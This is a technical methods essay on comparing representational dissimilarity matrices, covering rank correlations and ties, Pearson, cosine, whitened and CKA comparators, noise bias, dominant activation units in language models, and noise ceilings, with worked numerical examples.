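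The detailed target is one of 48 orders compatible with the binary target, because the same-category pairs can be ordered in two ways and the other pairs in 24. Under tau-a and rho-a, 24 of the 48 score higher than the binary target, so breaking the ties at random has an even chance of improving the score. Only 14 score higher under Spearman's rho, and only 13 under tau-b. To score higher than the binary target under tau-b, a complete order has to get at least five of the seven extra comparisons right.

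Four out of seven is barely better than guessing, and six distances are too few to justify adopting the detailed target. But the same handicap applies with thousands of distances, when a small advantage over guessing can be real.

### The highest score a tied target can reach

The binary target got nothing wrong, yet none of the four coefficients gave it a score of 1. The measured distances have no ties, so a target with ties cannot match their ranks completely. If T is the number of tied comparisons in the target, its highest possible tau-a is

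1 − T/N

and its highest tau-b is the square root of that. For rho-a the maximum is

1 − Σ(t³ − t)/(m³ − m)

where the sum runs over the groups of tied distances and t is the number of distances in each group. The highest Spearman correlation is again the square root. The binary target has groups of 2 and 4, so the sum is 6 + 60 = 66, and the maximum is 1 − 66/210 = 0.69 for rho-a and 0.83 for rho.

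| Target | Tau-a | Tau-b | Rho-a | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pictures, two equal categories | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 92 stimuli, two equal categories | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 100 stimuli, ten equal categories | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 7 days on a line | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 7 days on a circle, in steps | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

With ten categories, a target that makes no mistakes gets a tau-a of only 0.17, because about nine tenths of the pairs are between categories and the target says nothing about their order. A reader who expects correlations to run up to 1 could easily dismiss such a result. It helps to report the maximum next to the score. (This maximum comes from the ties alone. Noise in the measurements lowers the attainable score as well, which is what a noise ceiling estimates.)

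When the measured distances have no ties, a target's Spearman correlation equals its rho-a divided by its highest possible Spearman correlation. For two equal categories of 46 stimuli, dividing by 0.87 raises the score by 15%. For the ten categories, dividing by 0.50 doubles it. A target with no ties would therefore need more than twice the ten-category target's rho-a to get a higher Spearman correlation. Tau-b has a larger effect, raising the two-category target's tau-a by 41% and multiplying the ten-category target's by about 2.5.

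This factor depends only on the target, so it cancels out when a researcher compares the layers of a network against a single target. The layer with the highest rho also has the highest rho-a. The factor also doesn't affect the usual permutation test of a single target, because shuffling the stimulus labels moves the ties without changing their number. The p-value is therefore the same with either coefficient. The factor does matter when someone compares two targets with different numbers of ties.

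Papadimitriou and Prince compared such targets, but their result holds up. Under tau-b, the graded target is at a disadvantage because its fewer ties give it a larger denominator, yet it still scored higher. Under tau-a, both targets have the same denominator. So whichever version of Kendall's correlation they used, C − D must have been larger for the graded target, as long as the two targets covered the same pairs of words, which means the extra levels added more concordant comparisons than discordant ones.

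### When the true geometry loses

When the data are noisy, this handicap can make Spearman's correlation favor a simplified target over the true geometry. Suppose the detailed target in the example is the true geometry, and noise has scrambled the measured distances into the order 1 to 6. The binary target, which simplifies that geometry, then gets the higher score.

Tau-a is safer when targets predict ties. Each pair of distances that a target ranks rather than ties adds to the score, on average, the probability that the ranking is right minus the probability that it is wrong. If the larger of two true distances is more likely to be measured as larger, this difference is positive for every pair ranked in its true order, so no other target can have a higher expected tau-a than the true geometry. In a single noisy dataset, a simpler target may still score higher by chance.

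A simulation by Nili and colleagues, with 92 stimuli and 12 subjects, showed that the problem can arise with realistic data. They made the true geometry by blending a categorical RDM with an fMRI estimate of the RDM for human inferior temporal cortex. The true geometry scored significantly higher than every other candidate with tau-a, but with Spearman's correlation, two categorical targets scored significantly higher than the true geometry (signed-rank test across the 12 subjects).

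Adding more subjects would not have fixed this, because the extra credit for ties goes in the same direction for every subject, so a larger sample only makes the wrong answer more significant. Comparing the targets with the noise ceiling did not reveal the error either. Under Spearman's correlation, the true geometry and both categorical targets fell within the ceiling range, whereas under tau-a only the true geometry did.

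The simulation used only one geometry, which favoured categorical targets because it had a categorical RDM mixed into it. With a less categorical geometry, the simple targets would have had a larger deficit to overcome. The simulation therefore shows that the reversal can happen at a plausible level of noise, but not how often.

Nili and colleagues also ran both coefficients on real fMRI data from human inferior temporal cortex. Compared with tau-a, Spearman's correlation again favoured the categorical targets, so the choice of coefficient matters outside simulations too. The real data cannot show which coefficient is right, because nobody knows the true geometry. There were also only four subjects, too few for a test across subjects, so the study compared targets by resampling the stimuli instead.

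They recommend tau-a when some targets have ties and others make more detailed predictions, and Spearman's correlation as a good alternative when no target has ties. Later methods papers repeat this advice. For example, *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) recommends both coefficients but notes that tau-a avoids favouring simplified targets with few distinct values.

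### From tau-a to rho-a

The drawback of tau-a is that it takes more computation than Spearman's correlation, which only requires sorting the distances. With 92 stimuli, there are 4,186 distances, and computing tau-a directly means comparing almost 8.8 million pairs of them. A bootstrap repeats this on thousands of resampled datasets.

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt and colleagues) therefore recommends rho-a, which Maurice Kendall described in 1948. It takes about as long to compute as Spearman's correlation, and on average it gives a tied target no advantage over a random ordering of the same entries.

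Their other reason is that the upper limit of the noise ceiling is easier to compute for rho-a than for tau-a. Computing it requires the RDM that agrees best, on average, with all the subjects' RDMs. For rho-a, ranking the distances within each subject and averaging the ranks gives the exact answer. For tau-a, the problem is the same as finding the overall ranking that agrees best with the voters' rankings in an election where each voter ranks all the candidates, and no known method solves it efficiently when there are many candidates. For example, if three subjects order three distances as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three put A before B, two put B before C, and two put C before A, so no single order agrees with all the majorities. The software that accompanies the paper uses average ranks as an approximation for tau-a.

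Switching between rank correlations seems to lose little. In simulations that used layers of an image-recognition network as the rival hypotheses, Schütt and colleagues found that the various rank correlations were about equally good at telling the layers apart. But those targets were distances between activation patterns, so the simulations are better evidence about sensitivity in general than about ties.

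Tau-a and rho-a can still disagree about which target fits better, even without ties. With measured ranks 1 to 6 again, a target that ranks the distances 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 makes one large mistake by placing the third distance last, while a target that ranks them 3, 2, 1, 5, 4, 6 makes several smaller mistakes. Tau-a is higher for the first target (0.60 versus 0.47), but rho-a is higher for the second (0.71 versus 0.66). This is because tau-a only counts how many comparisons are wrong, while rho-a penalises a distance more heavily the further it is from its proper place. Neither is obviously better, and a researcher should choose between them before seeing the results.

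### Where Spearman's correlation does no harm

Many network studies still use Spearman's correlation, often with good reason. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained hundreds of networks to sort photographs into 2 to 64 broad classes. They compared the networks' RDMs with RDMs from human and monkey visual cortex, using Spearman's correlation "with average ranks for ties". Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched the cortical RDMs at least as well as networks trained on the usual 1,000.

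Mehta and Bonner computed every RDM from activity patterns, with 1 minus Pearson's correlation as the distance. These distances vary continuously, so even within a class, two pairs of images will hardly ever be exactly the same distance apart. Each distance therefore gets its own rank, and even if coarse training gives a network a block-like RDM, Spearman's correlation doesn't inflate its score through ties as it does for a binary target. If anything, a strongly clustered network is at a disadvantage, because tiny differences within a cluster count as full predictions about order.

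Exact ties do appear when they resample the images to estimate uncertainty, since the same image can be drawn twice. These ties fall in the same places in every network's RDM, so they do not favour one network over another. Speed also matters in this study, because its 5,000 images for the monkeys give about 12.5 million distances, and a direct count for tau-a would need some 78 trillion comparisons for each pair of RDMs.

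A few ties have little effect on the correlation, even when the target is written by hand. Cacioli's smooth target for numbers gives the same distance to any two pairs with the same ratio, such as 4 and 8 or 10 and 20. Using all the whole numbers from 4 to 20 as stimuli gives 136 distances and 9,180 comparisons between them, of which only 67 are tied. By the formula above, these ties raise the smooth target's Spearman correlation by less than 0.0002, which is too little to matter for the 0.02 gap between it and the target with a jump at 10. In the macaque study, distances between screen locations can easily coincide, especially if the locations form a regular grid. But the study uses a permutation test of a single target, which gives the same p-value whether or not the coefficient rewards ties.

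Ties are a concern when a categorical target competes with a graded or feature-based one. In those cases, rho-a removes the bias that ties introduce and requires no extra computation.

### When a tie is a claim

Tau-a and rho-a treat a tie as the absence of a prediction, so they suit a researcher who means to make no prediction about the tied pairs, but not one who predicts that the tied distances are equal.

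Suppose the measured distances for the four pictures were exactly binary: 2 for both same-category pairs and 8 for the four animal–tool pairs. The binary target would then be entirely right, and the detailed target would be wrong about all seven comparisons it adds. Yet tau-a gives both targets 8/15, because the seven comparisons are tied in the measurements and so add nothing to C or D, however the target orders them. Every other refinement of the binary target also gets 8/15. Rho-a likewise gives all these targets the same score, 0.69.

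Spearman's correlation and tau-b do better in this case, giving the binary target a perfect 1 and the detailed target 0.83 and 0.73 respectively. But they can't be relied on to test equality, because their advantage depends on ties in the measurements, and real measurements almost never have any. If the six distances were 2.00, 2.01, 8.00, 8.01, 8.02 and 8.03, they would have the same ranks as the original distances of 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9, so all four coefficients would return the scores in the earlier table. The binary target gets a Spearman correlation of 0.83 whether the animal–tool distances differ by hundredths or by half their size.

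Several of the hypotheses described so far predict ties. Neural collapse predicts that the labels are equally far apart. In a regular ring of weekdays, Monday is as far from Wednesday as Tuesday is from Thursday. Rank correlations can test the other predictions of such a hypothesis, but they cannot raise its score for correctly predicting equal distances.

One way to test a predicted tie is to measure how much of the variation in the measured distances lies within the tied groups. In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) scored 37 computational representations against inferior temporal cortex with tau-a and measured categorical structure separately. To measure categorical structure, they fitted a weighted sum of category RDMs, for categories such as animate things, faces and human bodies, to each RDM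 and recorded the share of the variance it explained. A share of 1 would mean that distances depend only on the categories. Inferior temporal cortex was significantly more categorical than any of the 28 representations with little or no training on labelled images, and also more categorical than every layer of a deep network trained on over a million labelled images.

In the four-picture example, the share of variance that the binary target explains is its squared Pearson correlation. This share is 0.86 for the original distances and above 0.999 for the distances that differ by hundredths, so it separates two cases that rank correlations cannot. But because it depends on the size of the distances, it lacks the protection against distortion that made ranks attractive.

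Another test keeps the ranks but needs repeated measurements. The researcher computes one RDM from half of the recordings and another from the rest, then correlates only the entries that the target ties. If the true distances are equal, the order in one half should not predict the order in the other, so a positive correlation suggests that the distances differ. However, the correlation could also come from noise. Noise inflates distance estimates, as Schütt and colleagues point out, and a stimulus with unusually noisy responses will seem far from everything in both halves. Distance estimates that combine independent measurements remove this bias.

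There is already evidence that distances within a category are not all equal in inferior temporal cortex. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between monkey and human distances for the animate images, which could not arise if all animate things were equally far apart. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte found that computational representations that categorised images better also matched the cortex's within-category distances more closely.

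There is little point in testing whether an artificial network's distances are exactly equal within a tied group. A network normally gives the same activations each time it receives the same input, so even a small difference between two distances cannot be attributed to measurement noise. It is more useful to test whether the differences within a tied group are small compared with the gap between groups, but a coefficient that uses only ranks cannot measure this.

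## Comparing the size of distances as well as their order

A researcher needs a comparator that uses the size of the distances, such as Pearson's correlation, to find out whether the differences within a tied group are small compared with the gap between groups.

In return, the researcher has to assume that equal steps in the target correspond to equal steps in the measured distances. If the instrument compresses large distances, that distortion lowers the target's Pearson correlation.

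### Pearson's correlation and cosine similarity

Pearson's correlation treats distances the way people treat degrees Celsius: differences between values matter, but the zero is arbitrary. Cosine similarity treats them like kelvins, so that zero means zero and one distance can be three times another. For measured distances d and target distances t,

cos(d, t) = Σdᵢtᵢ / √(Σdᵢ² × Σtᵢ²)

Subtracting each list's mean before using this formula gives Pearson's correlation. According to rsatoolbox's *Comparing RDMs*, a guide to a Python package for RSA, cosine similarity is the strictest of the usual comparators because it ignores only the overall scale of the distances. Pearson's correlation also ignores any constant added to all the distances, and rank correlations ignore any transformation that preserves their order.

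Suppose three researchers agree that the network separates animals from tools but disagree about how much closer two animals are to each other than an animal is to a tool. A fourth researcher believes all four pictures are equally far apart.

| Predicted distance within and between categories | Pearson | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
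| 1 and 1 | undefined | 0.92 |

Pearson's correlation cannot distinguish the first three targets. Cosine similarity is highest for the second, which is the correct result because the measured distances average 2.5 within categories and 7.5 between them. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) simulated a choice between two targets that differed only in the ratio of within-category to between-category distances. Selecting the target by Pearson's correlation gave the right answer half the time, which is chance level.

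The last row shows a drawback of cosine similarity. The equidistant target, which has no structure, still scores 0.92 because all the distances are positive. Diedrichsen and colleagues therefore suggest reporting its score as a baseline, so that readers can see that a cosine of 0.96 is only 0.04 higher.

### Ways to measure a distance

A comparator that uses the size of distances also depends on how the researcher measured them. Euclidean distance and its square put pairs in the same order but space them differently. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two patterns, so it does not depend on how strong each pattern is. Correlation distance is 1 minus Pearson's correlation across units, and it does not depend on either the strength or the average level of each pattern.

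Ignoring activation strength can cause problems when patterns are weak. Suppose two stimuli barely activate a layer of three units, producing (0.1, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.2), while two others activate it strongly, producing (1, 9, 1) and (2, 6, 2).

| Distance | Weak pair | Strong pair |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.17 | 3.32 |
| Squared Euclidean | 0.03 | 11 |
| Cosine | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Correlation | 2 | 0 |

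The weak patterns differ by only 0.1 in each unit, which could easily be noise in a brain recording, yet their correlation distance is 2, the largest possible value. The strong patterns have a correlation distance of 0 because both have the same low–high–low profile. Correlation distance also reverses which pair is farther apart, so comparing the RDMs by rank correlation would not remove the discrepancy.

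Researchers can still have good reasons to use correlation distance. An fMRI voxel averages over many neurons, which exaggerates differences in overall activity, and correlation distance reduces that effect by subtracting each pattern's mean. It also rescales the patterns to equal strength, which causes the problem with weak patterns, but a researcher can subtract the mean without rescaling.

### What squaring does to rival targets

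Squaring distances stretches the differences among large ones and compresses those among small ones. This can improve or worsen the fit to a binary target, depending on whether the gradations are mainly among the large distances or the small ones.

Suppose a network has the tree geometry described earlier, with distances of 1 for dog–cat, 2 for hammer–saw and 3 for the rest. The binary target's Pearson correlation with these distances is 0.93. Squaring the distances to 1, 4 and 9 makes the graded geometry look more binary and raises the correlation to 0.96, because the difference between the two same-category pairs becomes smaller relative to the gap between categories. If the researcher does not also square the tree target, its score drops from 1 to 0.99, and its lead over the binary target shrinks from 0.07 to 0.03.

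In the original four-picture example, most of the variation lies among the animal–tool pairs, so squaring the distances instead lowers the binary target's correlation from 0.93 to 0.87. A transformation that levels off at large distances raises it. For example, replacing each distance d with 2 − 2exp(−d²/20) gives 0.98. Spearman's correlation is 0.83 in all three cases.

A researcher who compares the sizes of distances should therefore put the target and the measurements on the same scale. Squared distances are the natural choice for feature-based targets. But squaring doesn't change a binary target of zeros and ones, so a researcher can't tell from that matrix whether the competing graded targets are on a different scale from the data.

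### Noise makes distances too large

Random noise pushes two patterns in different directions, which on average moves them apart. Even two stimuli with identical true patterns will have a positive measured distance. If a researcher averages M independent measurements of each stimulus, the expected squared distance is

E(d̂²ᵢⱼ) = d²ᵢⱼ + vᵢⱼ/M

where vᵢⱼ is the noise variance, in a single measurement, of the difference between the two patterns, summed over all units. If the noise is independent and equally strong for every stimulus, this adds the same amount to every squared distance. The order survives, and so does Pearson's correlation with squared target distances, apart from random error. Cosine similarity does not, because the zero has moved.

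Unequal noise can change the order of the measured distances. Suppose the true squared distance is 10 from A to B and 8 from A to C. Noise adds 1 for A and 1 for B, but the researcher discarded three quarters of the trials for C, so noise adds 4 for C. The expected measurements are then 12 from A to B and 13 from A to C, and no comparator can recover the true order from them.

Noise that two stimuli share, by contrast, makes them look too similar. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated four stimuli shown in a fixed sequence, with a noise correlation of 0.15 between neighbours. They compared two binary targets, one grouping the first stimulus with the second and the other grouping the first with the third. When the data contained only noise, Pearson's correlation favoured the first target in about 77% of simulations.

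Cross-validation removes this bias. The researcher computes the difference between two patterns separately in two independent parts of the data, then multiplies the two differences unit by unit and adds up the products. For example, two identical stimuli might differ by (2, −1) in the first part and by (−1, 1) in the second. The ordinary squared distances are 5 and 2, but the cross-validated distance is −2 − 1 = −3. Over many repetitions, the cross-validated distances average to the true value of zero, so some must be negative. With cross-validated distances, each of the two targets was chosen in exactly 50% of the simulations.

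However, cross-validation makes the distance estimates more variable. It multiplies the variance component due to noise alone by M/(M − 1), where M is the number of parts the data are split into. This doubles the component for two parts but adds only 14% for eight. When Diedrichsen and colleagues added a real signal to the sequence simulation, Pearson's correlation gave the correct answer about 65% of the time. Cross-validated distances with cosine similarity were less accurate than this with two parts and more accurate with more than two. When the noise was independent, Pearson's correlation was always more accurate.

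Neuroscientists often combine cross-validation with Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to noisy voxels and to voxels whose noise is correlated. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the pattern differences in the two parts and Σ is the covariance of the noise across voxels, the cross-validated squared Mahalanobis distance is

δ₁ᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ₂

The evidence for the noise weighting is mixed. Walther and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis*, found that the weighting made RDMs more reliable in four fMRI datasets, whichever distance they used. Ritchie, Lee Masson and colleagues (2021), in *The unreliable influence of multivariate noise normalization*, tested it on three other datasets and found that its effect varied widely. They advise caution about adding steps to the analysis.

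### Distances that share a stimulus

The errors in an RDM's entries are also correlated. Noise in the measured pattern for the dog affects the distances from the dog to the cat, the hammer and the saw. If the noise is independent and equally large for each stimulus, the errors in the differences dog minus cat and dog minus hammer correlate at 0.5, because half the noise variance in each comes from the dog. When the true distances are zero, the squared distances then correlate at 0.5², or 0.25. Distances that share no stimulus have uncorrelated errors.

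A whitened comparator allows for this. Let V be a matrix with a row and a column for each pair of stimuli, containing 1 on the diagonal, 0.25 where two pairs share a stimulus and 0 elsewhere. For squared distances d and t, the whitened cosine similarity is

dᵀV⁻¹t / √(dᵀV⁻¹d × tᵀV⁻¹t)

Whitened Pearson correlation uses the same formula as whitened cosine similarity, but first subtracts each list's mean. Both measures give less weight to the patterns of error that vary most because of noise. The most variable pattern is a rise or fall in all the distances together. With n stimuli, its variance is n times that of the least variable patterns, so whitening matters more in experiments with more stimuli.

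With squared distances between the four pictures, the plain cosine is 0.96 for the binary target and 0.83 for the equidistant one. Whitening changes these scores to 0.95 and 0.62. The equidistant target's score falls so far because this target predicts only the overall level of the distances.

### Centred kernel alignment

Machine-learning researchers often compare networks with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which looks like a different method. Instead of distances, linear CKA starts from the inner product of every pair of patterns, measured from the centre of the cloud. If aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ are these inner products in two systems,

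CKA = Σaᵢⱼbᵢⱼ / √(Σaᵢⱼ² × Σbᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over every cell, including the diagonal. The earlier test of whether any points could have a given set of distances used the same centred matrix, which a researcher can compute directly from squared distances.

Diedrichsen and colleagues prove that linear CKA equals whitened cosine similarity if the distances are ordinary squared Euclidean distances and V is computed for independent, identically distributed noise. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, gets the same measure by centring the rows and columns of both RDMs before taking their cosine similarity. The scores of 0.95 and 0.62 above are therefore also CKA scores. Williams shows that the equivalence also holds for a common non-linear form of CKA, whose distances level off in the same way as the transformation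 2 − 2exp(−d²/20).

The centring can change the sign of a result. Suppose one network places three stimuli at 1, −1 and 0 on a line, and another places them at 1, 1 and −2. The squared distances are 4, 1 and 1 in the first network and 0, 9 and 9 in the second. Their plain cosine is 1/3, their CKA is 0 and their Pearson correlation is −1. The Pearson correlation is negative because the pair that is farthest apart in one network is closest together in the other. CKA is zero because the positions in one network do not linearly predict the positions in the other. Williams points out that the plain cosine cannot fall below 1/3 for three points in a plane, but leaves open whether centring is generally desirable.

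Comparators often agree much better than this on real data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) measured how similar different people's RDMs were in each brain region. The regional scores from Pearson's and Spearman's correlations correlated at 0.99, and those from Pearson's correlation and CKA at 0.91. Compared with Pearson's correlation, CKA gave higher scores to lateral occipitotemporal cortex and lower ones to early visual areas, which the study attributes to CKA's sensitivity to the few dimensions with the most variance. CKA scores from brains also depend on how many neurons a researcher records. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that the usual estimators correct for a limited number of stimuli but not for a limited number of neurons.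 This matters less in a network, where a researcher can record every unit.

### Which comparator separates targets best

Schütt and colleagues also tested the other comparators in the simulations for *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, where they found little difference among rank correlations. They simulated data from 10 subjects, with 40 stimuli and two repeats. They judged each comparator by how widely it separated the scores of rival network layers relative to the random variation in those scores. Whitened cosine similarity did best, followed by whitened Pearson correlation. Rank correlations matched or beat plain Pearson correlation and plain cosine similarity.

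The result for rank correlations is surprising because they discard the sizes of the distances. It suggests that using those sizes helps little unless the researcher also allows for the correlated errors. Diedrichsen and colleagues likewise found that plain comparators fell clearly short of the best possible accuracy in three simulated fMRI experiments, while whitened ones came close to it. But the targets in these simulations made quantitative predictions about distances, which a hand-written target of zeros and ones seldom does. These results therefore don't justify switching from rho-a to a whitened comparator for every hypothesis.

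In practice, the choice comes down to three questions:

- Does the target predict the relative sizes of the distances, including which ones are zero? If it predicts only their order, a rank correlation such as rho-a is appropriate.
- Is the noise independent and equally strong for all stimuli? If so, ordinary distances keep their order on average. If not, the researcher needs cross-validated ones.
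- Are there independent repeated measurements of each stimulus? Cross-validation is impossible without them.

If the noise is unequal and there are no repeats, even the order of the distances is unreliable, and the researcher needs a different experiment. If the noise is equal, there are repeats, and the target predicts the sizes of the distances, the researcher can use either cross-validated Mahalanobis distance with whitened cosine similarity or ordinary Mahalanobis distance with whitened Pearson correlation. The first combination has a true zero, while the second has slightly less variance.

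Only the question about the target applies to noiseless activations, because there is no measurement noise to remove and a distance of zero means that two patterns are identical. Cosine similarity is therefore valid without cross-validation. CKA is still a reasonable comparator, but the argument that whitening makes the best use of noisy data does not apply here.

Noise matters again if each stimulus stands for an average over many inputs. For example, a researcher who averages a few web excerpts for each weekday should treat the variation between excerpts that Gupta and colleagues found as noise, and can cross-validate by using separate excerpts for the two parts.

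### Dominant dimensions in language models

Some language models present a different difficulty because one or a few of their units have values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. These massive activations stay largely the same whatever the input and act like constant bias terms, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026).

A constant value has no effect on Euclidean distance, because it cancels when one pattern is subtracted from another. It does affect cosine distance. The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine distance is 1. Adding a third unit with a value of 100 in both reduces it to 0.0001. This is less harmful to RSA than it looks. When every pattern has the same very large value c in one unit, the cosine distance between patterns x and y is approximately

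|x − y|² / 2c²

where x and y cover the remaining units. Cosine distance has turned into squared Euclidean distance on a tiny scale, and none of the comparators depends on overall scale. An average cosine close to 1 is therefore not enough to show that an RDM is useless.

A dominant unit distorts distances most when its value varies between stimuli. Euclidean distance then mostly measures that unit, and cosine distance shrinks between stimuli where its value is large. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that between one and five dimensions accounted for most of the variation in similarity between words in several language models. Removing one of them often completely changed which words were similar. These dimensions had little influence on the models' behaviour and seemed to be related to features such as punctuation and position.

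Some recent models still have this problem. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) computed the direction in which activations shift when a sentence becomes negative, separately for four languages. In Gemma 3 4B and 12B, a single unit accounted for 84 to 93% of the squared length of these directions. Setting that unit to zero lowered the average cosine between languages from 0.96 in both models to 0.64 in 4B and 0.67 in 12B. In Gemma 3 1B the cosine rose instead, from 0.54 to 0.64, and in the Qwen and Llama models it changed by at most 0.002. The unit had almost no effect on whether adding the direction made a translation negative, so in the two larger Gemma models it had exaggerated the agreement between languages. The directions were still substantially aligned without it.

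The layer matters too. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a maximum of only 30 to 40, in the final layers, in Llama-3-8B and OLMo 7B. In the middle layers of models with very large activations, one or two principal components can account for 50 to 90% of the variance. In the other models, that takes hundreds of components at every depth.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested several corrections on 19 networks that turn sentences into vectors. In GPT-2, the worst case, one unit held 41% of the variance and two random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996. Nine of the networks had more than 1% of their variance in a single unit. For these, the average Spearman correlation between cosine similarity and human labels of sentence pairs was 0.32. Removing the ten leading principal components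 raised it to 0.42, while removing ten random directions made little difference. Ranking the units within each pattern before comparing patterns raised the correlation by 0.05. This changes how the distances are measured, and is separate from ranking the distances in an RDM. Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine.

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each unit instead, by subtracting its mean across inputs and dividing by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean alone removes a constant offset, but a unit with high variance can still dominate the distances. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every unit the same influence, including units that hardly respond to anything, so it is safer to estimate the means and standard deviations from a large sample of text than from the few stimuli in the RDM.

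Any correction can remove relevant information, because a dimension with high variance may carry the property that the target describes. In the ten networks without a dominant unit, removing the leading components lowered the correlation with human labels by 0.014 because those components contained useful information. A researcher should therefore check how much of the variance the largest unit holds, choose a correction before scoring the targets, and report the scores with and without it. If removing one unit changes the preferred target, the ranking of the targets depends on that unit, and the researcher should then find out what it encodes.

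## Noise ceilings for brains and for networks

Even with a corrected RDM and a well-chosen comparator, a score of 0.24 is hard to judge on its own, because the target may be poor or the recordings may be so noisy that no target could do much better. A noise ceiling estimates the score the true target would reach on the same data, given the noise and the differences between subjects. The usual method, from Nili and colleagues, gives a lower and an upper bound on that score.

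### Deriving the two bounds

In a study with several subjects, a target's score is its average correlation with the subjects' RDMs. To find the highest possible score, shift and scale each list of distances so that its mean is 0 and its squares add up to 1, and do the same to the target. Pearson's correlation between two such lists is then the sum of their products, written t·z. For a target t and n subjects with lists z₁ to zₙ, the average score is

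(t·z₁ + t·z₂ + … + t·zₙ)/n = t·z̄

where z̄ is the average of the subjects' lists. This is largest when t is proportional to z̄, so no target can score higher than the group average does. Kriegeskorte, in *Advanced topics in RSA*, explains the same result with a picture. Each subject's RDM is a point, the squared distance between two standardised RDMs is 2(1 − r), and the point closest to all the subjects on average is their mean.

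The group average's score equals the length of z̄. The square of that length contains n products of a list with itself, which are all 1, and n(n − 1) products of two different subjects' lists, which average r, the mean correlation between two subjects. Dividing by n² and taking the root gives

upper bound = √[(1 + (n − 1)r)/n]

For the lower bound, the researcher correlates each subject with the average of the others. If all pairs of subjects correlate equally, the product of one subject's list with that average is r, and the average has a squared length of (1 + (n − 2)r)/(n − 1), so

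lower bound = r/√[(1 + (n − 2)r)/(n − 1)]

Suppose 12 subjects' RDMs correlate at 0.2 in pairs. The upper bound is √(3.2/12), or 0.52, and the lower bound is 0.2/√(3/11), or 0.38.

To see where the true target falls, suppose the subjects agree only because they share one signal g, the true geometry. Each subject's list is then

zₛ = √r g + √(1 − r) eₛ

where the noise eₛ is unrelated to g and to the other subjects' noise. Two subjects correlate at √r × √r = r, as required, and g correlates with each subject at √r, which is 0.45. The upper bound is too high because each subject supplies a twelfth of the average, noise included. The lower bound is too low because an average of 11 noisy subjects is an imperfect estimate of g.

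The same algebra works for Spearman's correlation if the researcher ranks the distances first. For tau-a it is only a guide.

### How the number of subjects matters

As the number of subjects grows, both bounds approach √r, where r is the correlation between subjects. The table uses r = 0.2, except in the last column, which shows the upper bound for uncorrelated subjects (r = 0).

| Subjects | Lower bound | True target | Upper bound | Upper bound for pure noise |
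|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

When r = 0, the upper bound is 1/√n and the lower bound is 0. In *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, Tan and Deng (2026) checked this on EEG recordings (electrical activity at the scalp) from 61 people who looked at street scenes in Berlin. Before each picture appeared, when the brain could not yet be responding to it, the upper bound averaged 0.128, which is 1/√61, and the lower bound was 0.000.

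A high upper bound therefore does not show that the data are good. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) used fMRI data from only three people. The upper bound in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, was 0.572, and it was still 0.548 after the stimulus labels were shuffled separately for each person.

With so few subjects, the lower bound can mislead as well. In V1 it was 0.051. An untrained network scored 0.053, and a target made from a single luminance value for each image scored 0.054, so both reached it. But if the three people agree equally with one another, a lower bound of 0.051 implies a correlation between subjects of about 0.037, and the true geometry would score √0.037, or 0.19. The luminance target reaches less than a third of that. (Leutenegger has since added a note that the untrained network's lead over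 trained ones depends on analysis choices, such as whether to standardise the units. The luminance score is enough to make the point about the bound.)

Many papers report scores as a percentage of the lower bound, so this affects published numbers. Tan and Deng's best network scored 0.098 against a lower bound of 0.193, or 51%. They also divided the network's correlation with the group-average RDM by the square root of that average's reliability, which gave 0.390/√0.732, or 0.46. The formulas above give almost the same answer from the lower bound alone, since they put the true target's score at 0.22, and 0.098 is 44% of that. With 61 subjects the choice of method hardly matters, but with three it turns 28% into over 100%. A correlation of 0.46 with the true geometry means that the network accounts for 21% of the variance in it, so "half the ceiling" does not mean half the structure.

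### What reaching the ceiling means

If the best target falls below the ceiling, Nili and colleagues advise looking for a better one. If it reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is far below 1, they advise collecting better data, because the present data aren't good enough to show what the target still gets wrong. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* makes the same point in terms of testing, that a target cannot be statistically rejected with the data if it is not significantly below the ceiling.

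Wrong targets can pass this test. A target whose correlation with the true geometry is c scores c√r on average, so with 12 subjects and r = 0.2 it reaches the lower bound if c is at least 0.86. In the earlier example of a tree in which animals are more alike than tools, the binary target had a correlation of 0.93 with the true distances. It would score 0.42 here, between the ceiling's lower and upper bounds. With 50 subjects, the minimum c rises to 0.96, so the same target would fall below the lower bound.

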